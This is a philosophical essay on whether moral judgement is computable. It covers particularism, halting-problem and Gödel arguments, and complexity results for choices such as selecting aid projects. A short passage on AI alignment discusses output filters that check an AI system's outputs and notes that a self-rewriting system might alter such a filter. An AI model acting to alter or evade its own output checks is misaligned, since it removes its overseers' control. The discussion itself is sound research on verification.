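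Richard Holton has suggested that moral principles contain a hidden clause, "and that's it". Breaking a promise, for example, is wrong if no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. Holton thinks that each moral truth is explained by some principle of this kind, but that no finite set of these principles explains them all. Computer scientists have long written programs that work in a similar way, drawing a conclusion by default and withdrawing it when given a fact that defeats it. Neither such a program nor a person can rule out that some unreported fact would change the verdict again.

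If the principles really have no end, any program with a finite list of them will fail in some cases. People have an advantage over the program only if they can judge those cases correctly. Ridge and McKeever describe an argument that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of considerations mattered and affected one another in regular ways. Some critics reply that even a wise person may fail in utterly new circumstances. That is plausible, but it undermines the claim that a good judge can succeed where such a program fails.

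Endless exceptions might prevent an algorithm from deciding every moral question, but a program could still reproduce a person's judgements, because Aaronson's look-up table would cover every exception anyone had time to describe to that person.

Particularists also expect more of a moral principle than an algorithm has to provide. Both sides of the debate generally accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. A complete non-moral description of a case therefore settles the verdict, and so there is a function from descriptions to verdicts. Ridge and McKeever report that nobody in the debate counts this function as a moral principle, because it might be an enormous list that is full of irrelevant details and explains nothing. But an algorithm only has to return the right output, not explain it.

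### Is there a pattern to learn?

Some particularists make the stronger claim that moral distinctions are "shapeless". On this view, cruel acts have nothing in common that we could describe without moral terms. One may be a blow, another a joke and another a silence. Someone who did not already see what made them cruel could not tell which other acts belonged with them.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree on how to apply them to new cases. They infer that the examples must have a pattern that people pick up. If twenty yes-or-no facts mattered, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible cases. If a coin toss decided the verdict on each, a child who had memorised the verdicts on 1,000 cases would do no better than chance on the rest. Real children do much better than that with new cases of cruelty.

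McDowell had already considered how such learning works. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few instances and talks about why, and the pupil then manages new ones. McDowell admits that this is remarkable, but thinks a hidden formula would only make it harder to explain, because the pupil would have to guess the formula from the same few instances. He thinks a little teaching is enough to refine people's sense of which situations are alike because human beings share much of their nature and way of life. Dancy compares moral concepts to the word "and". He denies that the uses of the word share a core meaning, yet competent speakers understand both "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?" In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu defends the shapelessness thesis and finds no compelling argument against it in the work of Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

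McDowell is right that the pupil need not discover a formula, but there can be a pattern that nobody can state. People recognise a friend's face from many angles without being able to explain how, and neural networks have learnt to recognise faces too. Language models also use "and" in all the ways that Dancy mentions, though no one gave them a definition that covers all those uses. So if moral concepts are like "and", we should expect a program to be able to learn them.

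A particularist could still say that only a creature with human interests would find the pattern. Dreyfus took this view of neural networks. He accepted that they do not need explicit rules, but thought they would generalise as we do only if they had our needs and emotions and something like our bodies. This is a better objection than the one about rules, because any finite set of examples can be continued in many ways, as the pupil who wrote 1004 shows. Researchers can also test it, because it is a prediction about how machines will judge new cases.

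Even the million coin tosses would fit in a look-up table, so the lack of any pattern would hinder learning but not computing.

### Truths that do not support one another

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives another reason to expect that machines will find ethics hard to learn. Truths about the physical world are systematic, in that they do not contradict one another and many of them follow from others. Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single cross. Suppose we know three more things about it:

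- The cross is not in the top row.
- It is not in the bottom row.
- It is not in the right-hand square of the middle row.

The cross must be in the middle row, so we can infer without being told that it is not in the right-hand column. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that language models could overcome errors and gaps in their training data because all truths are connected in this way.

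Queloz doubts that this will work in ethics, and draws on the value pluralism of the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, that these often conflict, and that no common scale or fixed order of priority resolves the conflicts. If two maps disagree about whether Paris is west of Prague, one of them is wrong. But if a truthful answer would hurt a friend, honesty may require us to give it and kindness may require us not to, without either requirement being a mistake. Whichever we choose, we may regret what we gave up. A program that deleted one of the two requirements to stay consistent would therefore represent morality less accurately.

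A program called Kaleido identifies considerations both for and against an act. It was trained on about 218,000 values, rights and duties that the language model GPT-4 generated for 31,000 situations described by people. Given a case such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates a hundred considerations and removes those that are irrelevant or repetitive. It then scores the rest for relevance and for whether they support or oppose the act. Queloz thinks this could help remind people of considerations they had overlooked. But the scores mostly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value. They do not measure how much honesty matters between these two friends, and Queloz argues that Kaleido could not infer this from the other moral truths it has learnt.

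He concludes that machines will find it harder to learn ethics than geography, which is a claim about learning, not computability. Kaleido computes its outputs, including the conflicts between values. The claim about learning is plausible for close conflicts, but ethics still leaves plenty of room to infer one verdict from another. If it is wrong to read Ann's letters for fun, it is wrong to read Ben's for fun too, unless the cases differ in some other way. MedEthEx inferred most of its advice on refusals of treatment from four verdicts. Asking ethicists who have not seen its rules to judge the remaining cases would be a small test of how far such inference can go.

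People also have to go beyond the cases they learnt from, and they cannot rely on connections between moral truths if there are none. Queloz argues that they have to decide what is most important to them. Someone who has weighed every consideration for a career in philosophy and for one in consulting may still have to discover which matter most to her. An adviser can inform that decision but cannot make it for her. Queloz takes this to support Berlin and Williams, who wrote that practical decision "could not in principle be made completely algorithmic".

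This is convincing about careers, where the right choice depends partly on who is choosing. It is less convincing about a doctor deciding whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The patient could reasonably object if the answer depended on what mattered most to the doctor on duty. Even for careers, the argument shows only that nobody else, human or machine, can make the woman's decision for her. Her own brain might still reach it by computation.

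## Are there moral questions that no algorithm can decide?

The rule "Release the engineer if her software is safe, and otherwise detain her" is about as clear as a moral rule can be. It needs no list of exceptions or judgement about which fact matters most, but no algorithm can apply it correctly to every piece of software. The obstacle is the halting problem, the task of determining, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

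### Why no program can predict every program

It is easy to see that a program that counts to ten will stop and that one that keeps adding 1 will not. But suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, with *n* greater than 2, and stops when it finds some. It will run for ever, though nobody could prove this until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994. Running a program does not always show whether it will stop, because one that has not stopped after a year might stop tomorrow.

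*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof that the problem has no general solution. The proof relies on programs being text, which means a program can take another program, or even itself, as input.

1. Suppose someone has written a program, Predictor, that takes any program and any input and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs for ever".
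2. We use Predictor to build a program called Contrary. Contrary takes a program *p* and runs Predictor to find out whether *p* would stop if it had its own text as input.
3. If Predictor outputs "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop. If Predictor outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
4. Now we give Contrary its own text. If Predictor outputs "stops", Contrary runs for ever, and if Predictor outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops. Predictor is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

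Turing proved in his 1936 paper that no algorithm can tell for every machine whether it will ever print a given symbol. Textbooks often credit the same paper with the closely related proof about halting, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear there and that Turing's machines were meant to run for ever. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument about halting in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

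A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. A single question cannot be undecidable. For example, if the question is whether a particular program ever stops, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. So mathematics could show at most that no single algorithm correctly answers every moral question of a certain kind.

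### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe one such question. An engineer with a criminal past, who says she has reformed, has written the software for a railway switch. The software might contain hidden instructions to send a train towards people working on the line, perhaps on a set date or after a particular sequence of signals. She hands over the complete source code. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe whatever signals it receives, and otherwise keep her in custody.

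In their easier dilemmas, the agent lacks information. For example, someone shoots a woman who is trying to turn a switch towards the workers, without knowing that the switch has rusted solid. The guard at the railway, by contrast, can inspect the code, and what the software will do does not depend on chance or on anyone's free will. One of the guard's two possible acts is clearly right.

The engineer also promises that her software always finishes quickly, in a time roughly proportional to the number of signals. That seems to remove the halting problem, since every run is certain to stop, but it doesn't. Take any program *B* and any input *y*, and build switch software that works like this:

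1. Receive a sequence of *n* signals.
2. Run the first *n* steps of *B* on *y*.
3. If *B* has stopped by then, send the train towards the workers. Otherwise, send it along the clear track.

Suppose *B* stops at its fifth step.

| Number of signals | Has *B* stopped? | Where the train goes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | clear track |
| 4 | no | clear track |
| 5 | yes | workers |
| 6 | yes | workers |

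If *B* never stops, the train takes the clear track however many signals arrive. So the software is harmful on some input exactly when *B* stops on *y*. A robot that always judged the engineer correctly would solve the halting problem, because we could turn any program into switch software, give it to the robot and see whether the engineer went free. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, no algorithm can judge every such case correctly.

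The robot could eventually expose any malicious software by testing every sequence of one signal, then every sequence of two, and so on. But if the software is safe, these tests will never end, and the robot may hold an innocent engineer forever. If it releases every engineer after a fixed time, it will sometimes free a saboteur.

### Facts, evidence and real switches

The railway case shows that no algorithm can return the correct answer to every moral question, provided that each of these cases has a correct answer. But the difficulty comes from the facts rather than from ethics. A railway inspector who cared only about the cost of repairs would face the same difficulty, and perfect moral insight would not help anyone determine whether *B* stops. Any subject whose answers can depend on what programs do has undecidable questions for the same reason.

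Englert and colleagues also define the right act by whether the software really is safe. But many people would say that a guard acted rightly if it tested the software thoroughly for a month, found nothing wrong and released the engineer, even if a train later killed someone. On this view, what the guard ought to do depends on the evidence it could reasonably collect. An algorithm can follow the rule "release her after a month of clean tests" in every case.

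The proof requires signal sequences of unlimited length and software that can keep track of them. The controller of a real switch has limited memory, so a checker could in principle decide the question by going through every state the controller can be in. But Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a memory of one million bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so the answer would take far too long to compute.

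Englert and colleagues concede that the impossible cases might be rare and artificial. They add that it is hard even to say what share of programs are difficult, because there are infinitely many programs and the share depends on how one encodes them. Some real programs do have hidden triggers. The Michelangelo computer virus, for instance, activated only on a particular date.

The result also applies well beyond railways. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its outputs have a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. Melo and colleagues apply this to AI. Even if people agreed on an exact test for acceptable outputs, no algorithm could determine for every AI system whether all its outputs would pass. So verifying a robot guard's conduct is, in general, no easier than verifying the engineer's software.

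### Passamonti's drone

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) draws a much broader conclusion, that the halting problem prevents some machines from being moral agents. The essay is about machines that reason from moral principles they have learned from examples of human conduct. Its main case is a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise harm to bystanders and respect international law. The drone is already on course to bomb an airbase when its sensors detect civilians gathering there, and its program starts to work out whether to abort the mission. If that calculation never ends, the drone will bomb the base without having decided whether to abort, because nothing replaced the earlier decision.

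Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would establish in advance whether the drone's program will reach a new decision, and argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation, and in time.
2. No machine can establish in advance that a program of this kind will always reach a decision.
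3. So nobody can guarantee that it will.
4. So a program of this kind is not a moral agent.

The second premise does not follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but we can still be certain about a particular program. MedEthEx, for example, learned its rules about refusals of treatment from experts' verdicts, but it only has to check three scores against four sets of conditions, so it stops after at most twelve comparisons. A standard neural network, as Melo and colleagues note, also performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input. We can count its multiplications even if, as Passamonti stresses, nobody can understand what it has learned.

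Other programs might run for ever. A theorem prover can search endlessly for a proof that does not exist, and a language model might never produce the marker that ends its answer. Programmers deal with this by setting a time limit and a default action to take if the program exceeds it. The drone could turn back unless its program approved the strike again within two seconds of detecting the civilians. It would then always reach a decision, but the decision might be wrong, since the aircraft it spared might go on to kill more people than the strike would have. Much of the danger in Passamonti's story comes from a badly chosen default, which is to carry on with the attack. The drone would need a time limit even if its program were certain to stop, because an answer that arrived after the bombing would be useless.

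The first premise is also too strict. Passamonti writes that a human operator would always make a new decision, even if only to continue. But people sometimes freeze in an emergency, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a given operator won't. We still consider operators moral agents. The halting problem therefore doesn't show that a program can't be one, though there may be better reasons to think so.

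### Asking for a proof

The railway could require the engineer to prove that the software is safe, rather than leaving the robot to find out. Englert and colleagues recommend that makers of intelligent machines supply the software with an exact specification and a computer-checkable proof that it meets the specification. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but an algorithm can always check one by confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by the rules. The robot would refuse any software that came without a valid proof.

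Melo and colleagues take a similar approach to AI. They would build systems from components already proved acceptable, rather than inspect arbitrary systems afterwards. One of their designs adds a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an approved default. A counter ensures that the whole system stops. They admit that the main practical difficulty is writing the filter. In the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), they propose making a guaranteed stop part of the definition of acceptable behaviour.

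Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this makes one fixed system checkable but does not guarantee what the system will become if it rewrites its own code. The objection identifies a real limit of a single check. The filter would still work after such a change if the system could not alter it, but the designers would also have to prove that the system could not.

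Requiring proofs also means rejecting some safe software. Suppose every safe program could be proved safe from some trustworthy set of axioms. The robot could then alternate between trying one more sequence of signals and checking one more possible proof. It would eventually find either a harmful sequence or a proof of safety, so it would judge every case correctly, which is impossible. So whatever axioms the railway accepts, some safe software can't be proved safe from them. This matters little to an honest engineer, who can usually write software that is easier to prove safe.

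### Could a human guard do better?

Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about a human guard. If human thinking is computable, an algorithm could reproduce the guard's verdicts, and she would get some cases wrong or never reach a verdict on them, just as the robot does. People would have an advantage only if human thinking were not computable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that it is not, and Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989.

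They start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving further sentences from them, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. For any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that means, in effect, "This sentence is not provable in this system." He showed that if the system proved this sentence, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence, and since that is what the sentence states, the sentence is true.

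Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applies this to the mind:

1. The sentences that a machine can produce as true are those that some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the machine is not a complete model of the mind.
5. The same holds for any machine that anyone might propose, so the mind is not a machine.

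Adding the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom does not help, because this creates a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Turing had objected that a person outdoes only one machine at a time, and that some other machine might well do better. Lucas replied that he did not need to beat all machines at once. Someone who thinks the mind is a machine must name a single machine that can do everything the mind can, and Lucas would then look for the sentence that machine cannot prove.

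Suppose someone claims that a formal system *F* captures all the guard's mathematical reasoning. The engineer's software, on receiving *n* signals, checks the first *n* possible proofs in *F* and sends the train towards the workers if one of them proves that 0 = 1. If *F* is consistent, the software is safe. But Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so *F* cannot prove that the software is safe. If Lucas is right, the guard can see that it is safe and let the engineer go.

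She can do so only if she can see that *F* is consistent. This standard objection goes back to Hilary Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* reports a "wide consensus" that arguments of this kind fail. Gödel proved that if *F* is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that *F* can prove this conditional as well as we can. A system that captured human reasoning might be as complicated as the brain, and we have no reason to expect that anyone could inspect it and see that it is consistent.

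Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake and not as a policy, since they withdraw one of the two statements when they notice. He added that we have to assume we are consistent if we are to think at all. But an assumption we have to make can still be false, and Lucas himself mentions that early set theory seemed like common sense and turned out to be contradictory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts a similar point from Drew McDermott, that Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of a theorem about colouring maps stood from 1879 to 1890.

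Paul Benacerraf objected that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. She could not then write down her own Gödel sentence, let alone see that it was true. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help her. They might help her write it down, but to see that it was true she would still need to know that the system was consistent. C. H. Whiteley tried to use the same kind of argument against Lucas, with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". The rest of us can apparently see that it is true, while Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. Yet hardly anyone would conclude from this that the rest of us have a kind of mind that Lucas lacked.

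### Penrose's second argument

In 1994, Penrose published an argument that does not require anyone to inspect *F*. In Chalmers's simplified version, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose I know that *F* captures my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads me to a false conclusion. So I know that *F* is sound.
3. If I add to *F* the true statement that *F* captures my reasoning, the enlarged system, *F*′, is also sound.
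4. So I know that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
5. But *F*′ cannot prove that sentence, although *F*′ contains everything I have used to reach it. This is a contradiction, so *F* does not capture my reasoning.

The argument shows at most that I could not know that *F* captures my reasoning, which is close to what Benacerraf had already allowed. Chalmers thinks the real fault is the claim that I know my reasoning is sound. Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If I believed it, I would believe something false. So if my reasoning is sound, I do not believe it, and it is true. But if I *know* that my reasoning is sound, I can follow this argument and come to believe the sentence, which makes it false. The contradiction arises without assuming that I am a machine, so denying that I am one does not remove it.

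Logicians have since tried to state Penrose's argument exactly. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that it requires notions of truth and provability that can apply to sentences about truth and provability. Such notions easily lead to paradox, and Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, concludes that no consistent theory permits a straightforward version of the argument. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) observes that most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing but disagree about what is wrong with them.

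Gödel was more cautious than either. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that nobody could ever solve. He believed the mind surpasses machines, because he thought reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. But he recognised that his theorems do not rule out the other possibility.

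Lucas hoped that his argument would make room for morality, because science would no longer force us to see people as automata. But even if the argument worked, it would concern sentences of arithmetic, and someone would still have to show that recognising cruelty, or knowing when a promise no longer binds, uses the same ability as recognising a Gödel sentence. Lucas also granted that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. His argument is therefore consistent with moral behaviour being one of the pieces that a machine could simulate.

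## Would the right answer take too long to compute?

An algorithm guaranteed to find the right answer may still take longer than anyone can wait. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Some ordinary moral choices involve so many possible combinations that nobody knows a tractable algorithm for them.

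### Choosing aid projects

Suppose a charity is considering a well, a clinic and a supply of water-purifying tablets for a village. Alone, they would have net benefits of 4, 5 and 3. The clinic works better with clean water, so choosing the well and the clinic together adds 2. The tablets waste money and staff if there is a well, so choosing both subtracts 4.

| Projects | Total benefit |
|---|---|
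| well | 4 |
| clinic | 5 |
| tablets | 3 |
| well and clinic | 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 |
| well and tablets | 4 + 3 − 4 = 3 |
| clinic and tablets | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| all three | 4 + 5 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 10 |

The best choice is to fund the well and the clinic. A charity that judged each project separately would fund all three, because each does some good on its own.

Each project is either in or out of a set, so *n* projects form 2*ⁿ* − 1 non-empty sets. Thirty projects form 1,073,741,823, which would take someone 34 years to consider at one set a second. A computer that checked a billion sets a second would finish in about a second, but each extra project doubles the work, so it would need 13 days for 50 projects and about 37 years for 60. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, does the same calculation for salads with 60 possible ingredients, but misprints the answer as 37 billion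 years. A computer a thousand times faster would let the charity consider only about ten more projects in the same time.

The problem is hard because the projects interact. If they did not affect one another, the charity could go down the list once and fund everything with a positive benefit. The problem is also manageable if the charity can afford only one or two of 30 projects, since there are just 465 such sets. It gets harder if the order matters, as when building a road first makes the clinic cheaper to build. Four projects form 15 sets, but Stenseke counts 64 plans when different orders count as different plans.

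### Easy to check, hard to find

Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions, so suppose the charity asks whether any set of projects has a total benefit of at least 100. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some tractable algorithm answers. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a tractable algorithm can confirm a "yes", given the right evidence. If only pairs of projects interact, the charity's question is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed set of up to 30 projects by adding at most 30 separate benefits and 435 interactions.

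A problem is NP-hard if a tractable algorithm for it would lead to a tractable algorithm for every problem in NP. The classic example is 3-SAT, which consists of a list of conditions with three alternatives each. The question is whether all the conditions can hold together. Suppose someone planning a party has two conditions:

- Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cal stays away.
- Ann stays away, or Ben stays away, or Cal comes.

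We can turn any puzzle of this kind into a choice of aid projects:

1. For each condition, create three projects, one for each alternative, and make each worth 1.
2. Let two projects clash if they come from the same condition or contradict each other, as "Ann comes" and "Ann stays away" do. Each clash costs 2.
3. Ask whether any set is worth at least as much as the number of conditions, which here is 2.

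A clash subtracts more than an extra project adds, so the only way to reach 2 is to choose one project from each condition with no clashes. Choosing "Ben comes" and "Ann stays away" does this, so the party can go ahead. The translation is quick however long the list is. A tractable algorithm for choosing aid projects would therefore give a tractable way to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP, so the charity's problem is NP-hard.

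Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same class, but most computer scientists expect they are not. If they differ, no tractable algorithm finds the best set of projects in every case, though many cases may still be easy.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, the time needed to solve an NP-hard problem grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, but it doesn't follow that the time grows exponentially, like 2*ⁿ*. People often take "NP-hard" to mean exponential growth, and Stenseke explains intractability in this way. To reach that stronger conclusion, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that for some number *c* greater than 0, the worst cases of 3-SAT with *n* variables take at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps. As recently as May 2025, de Haan (2025), in *Subexponential-time complexity and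 the ETH*, taught students to derive exponential lower bounds from it.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that beat every such bound. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered OpenAI's proof in the blog post "The Exponential Time Refutation". Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), where the exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore constants, a puzzle with 65,536 variables would need 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ steps instead of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, and the smaller number still has almost 5,000 digits. Since this running time is not a fixed power of *n*, the question of P versus NP remains open.

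If every project is worth 1 and clashing projects cannot be chosen together, the charity's problem is known as independent set. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists this among the problems that now have faster-than-exponential algorithms too. It reports no such improvement for several problems in which the chosen items must form a connected network, as they would if the charity had to link all its clinics by road. So showing that a moral choice is NP-hard no longer supports the claim that making it takes exponential time.

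The new algorithms don't help with 60 projects. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits. The time needed may also still grow almost exponentially. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues argue that an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is still plausible. This hypothesis would rule out solving 3-SAT in a time such as 2 to the power *n*⁰·⁹⁹, which is far faster than the new algorithms.

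### When every set needs its own study

Suppose the charity has no formula for the benefits and can only find out how much good a set of projects would do by commissioning a study of that set. It must then commission a study of every set, because any set it left out might be better than all the others. This proof does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and it would hold even if P equalled NP. Stenseke's calculation about plans of action is of the same kind, because he imagines an agent that learns the value of each plan by asking an all-knowing adviser one question at a time. The refutation does not affect his result.

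The proof assumes that studying some sets reveals nothing about the rest, which is rarely true of real projects. If projects interact only in pairs, the charity can calculate the benefits of every other set from studies of the 465 sets with one or two projects. Only computation then remains, and a clever algorithm might avoid going through the sets one by one. This possibility is easy to overlook. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, criticised a published argument that satisfiability problems require something close to exhaustive search, objecting that it rested on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

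### Consequences, rules and virtues

In an early analysis from 2005, Carson Reynolds suggested that judging acts by their consequences is practical in simple situations, but that following rules becomes more practical as the number of people, possible acts and future steps grows. Stenseke's study is much broader and also covers virtue ethics, which concerns the character a person develops rather than single acts.

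Consequentialists have to predict what will happen as well as compare results. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Calculating the chance of the final effect is tractable if the causes form a simple chain, but in an arbitrary network even a reliable approximation is NP-hard. Acting well is harder still in a world that changes while one is looking elsewhere. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any child nobody is watching may be getting into mischief. In general, finding the best way to divide attention in such a situation is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE, which includes all of NP, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a tractable amount of memory, however long it takes.

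Following a rule can be much quicker. In one version of the golden rule, a machine checks whether each possible act would satisfy its own preferences if someone else did it. With ten acts and 20 preferences, that takes 200 comparisons. But by this test a judge should never send anyone to prison, because the judge would not want to be imprisoned. If the machine checks the preferences of 50 other people instead, it needs 10,000 comparisons, which is still easy. The difficulty is finding out what those people prefer.

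A machine also needs a lot of computation to work out which rules everybody should follow. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Finding an equilibrium that gives the players the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. If the players can coordinate by a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights, a tractable algorithm can find some equilibrium, but finding the best one is still NP-hard in many games with a large number of players.

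Stenseke reviews a result suggesting that limited computing power can improve behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round. They therefore have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players whose memories are too small to count the rounds can keep cooperating.

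For virtue ethics, Stenseke considers how hard it is to learn good judgement from examples. Suppose a learner is choosing among *N* possible rules for recognising courage, and one of them is always right. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of ending up with a rule that is wrong in no more than a fraction ε of new cases, it is enough to see this many examples:

(1/ε) × ln(*N*/δ)

With a million possible rules, 20 × ln(100,000,000), or about 369, examples are enough for an error of at most 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Doubling the number of rules adds only 14 examples. But the new cases must come from the same source as the examples, and the learner still has to find a rule that fits the examples, which can be NP-hard.

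Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but some of the results behind this conclusion are more secure than others. In the table below, "NP-complete" means both NP-hard and in NP. EXPTIME is a class of problems, and mathematicians have proved that some of them are intractable.

| Task | Difficulty | Tractable if P = NP? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some explanation of the evidence is probable enough | NP-complete | yes |
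| Plan a fixed number of steps ahead with incomplete information | PSPACE-complete | unknown |
| Reason about what everyone knows that everyone knows | EXPTIME-complete | no |
| Find the best plan by asking about each plan separately | 2*ⁿ* − 1 questions | no |
| Plan for an unlimited future with incomplete information | undecidable | no |

The last three rows are enough for Stenseke's conclusion if a perfect machine must find the exact answer to every problem of these kinds, however large. That is a very high standard. MedEthEx, the program that advises on refusals of treatment, needs at most twelve comparisons. Stenseke also expects machines to do better than people at a range of ethical tasks. If brains compute, his results also rule out morally perfect people by the same standard.

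### Settling for less than the best

One way round intractability is to accept an answer that is close to the best. Suppose a charity can build two of three clinics in a region with six northern and six southern villages. The northern clinic would serve all six northern villages, the southern clinic all six southern ones, and the central clinic four northern villages and three southern ones. At each stage, a greedy algorithm picks the clinic that adds the most villages, so it picks the central clinic, which serves seven, and then the southern clinic, which adds three. That makes ten villages, whereas the northern and southern clinics together would serve all twelve.

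Mathematicians have proved that the greedy method achieves at least 63 per cent of the best total when projects never do harm and each adds less the more the charity has already funded. No such guarantee applies when projects can clash, as the well and the tablets do. For some problems, including finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit, even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

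Stenseke mostly sets approximation aside because someone would have to decide how close is close enough, and the answer may vary from case to case. That is a moral decision, and a percentage alone is not enough to make it. The greedy plan achieves 83 per cent of the best total, but the whole shortfall falls on two northern villages that get no clinic. Insisting on the exact best answer is also a moral choice. If finding it would take 37 years, people will die while the charity is still calculating, so a consequentialist has to count the harm caused by the delay.

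### Breadth and depth

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a way to think about how to use limited computing power. Like the theory that people use easier substitutes for agreement, it treats moral thinking as a use of scarce resources, but it starts from what makes moral problems demanding. It represents a situation as a network in which the points are people or other beings that matter and the links show who affects whom. Breadth is the total number of points and links the agent tracks. Depth is how many steps ahead the agent works out the consequences.

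In the simplest model, thinking takes αb + βbHᵖ units of computation, where *b* is breadth, *H* is depth, and α, β and *p* are constants. Suppose all three constants are 1, so thinking takes *b*(1 + *H*) units. Suppose also that the agent can use at most 1,000 units and that everyone in the group affects everyone else.

| People | Breadth | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 65 |
| 10 | 10 + 45 = 55 | 17 |
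| 20 | 20 + 190 = 210 | 3 |
| 40 | 40 + 780 = 820 | 0 |

An agent that considers 40 people can therefore look only at their present situation. To look further ahead, it has to leave some people out or treat groups of people as if they were one.

Kanwal and colleagues measure the damage as regret, the difference in long-run value between the best possible act and the one the limited agent chooses. They illustrate it with a social network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects the two pairs. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads slowly. In the scores below, closer to zero is better.

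| Steps counted | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| all | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead sanctions the connector, with a regret of about 0.32. One who looks further ahead sees the resentment spreading through all the connector's links and leaves the connector alone. Too little breadth does the same damage, because a moderator who lumps the connector together with the extremists cannot sanction only the extremists, however far ahead the moderator looks.

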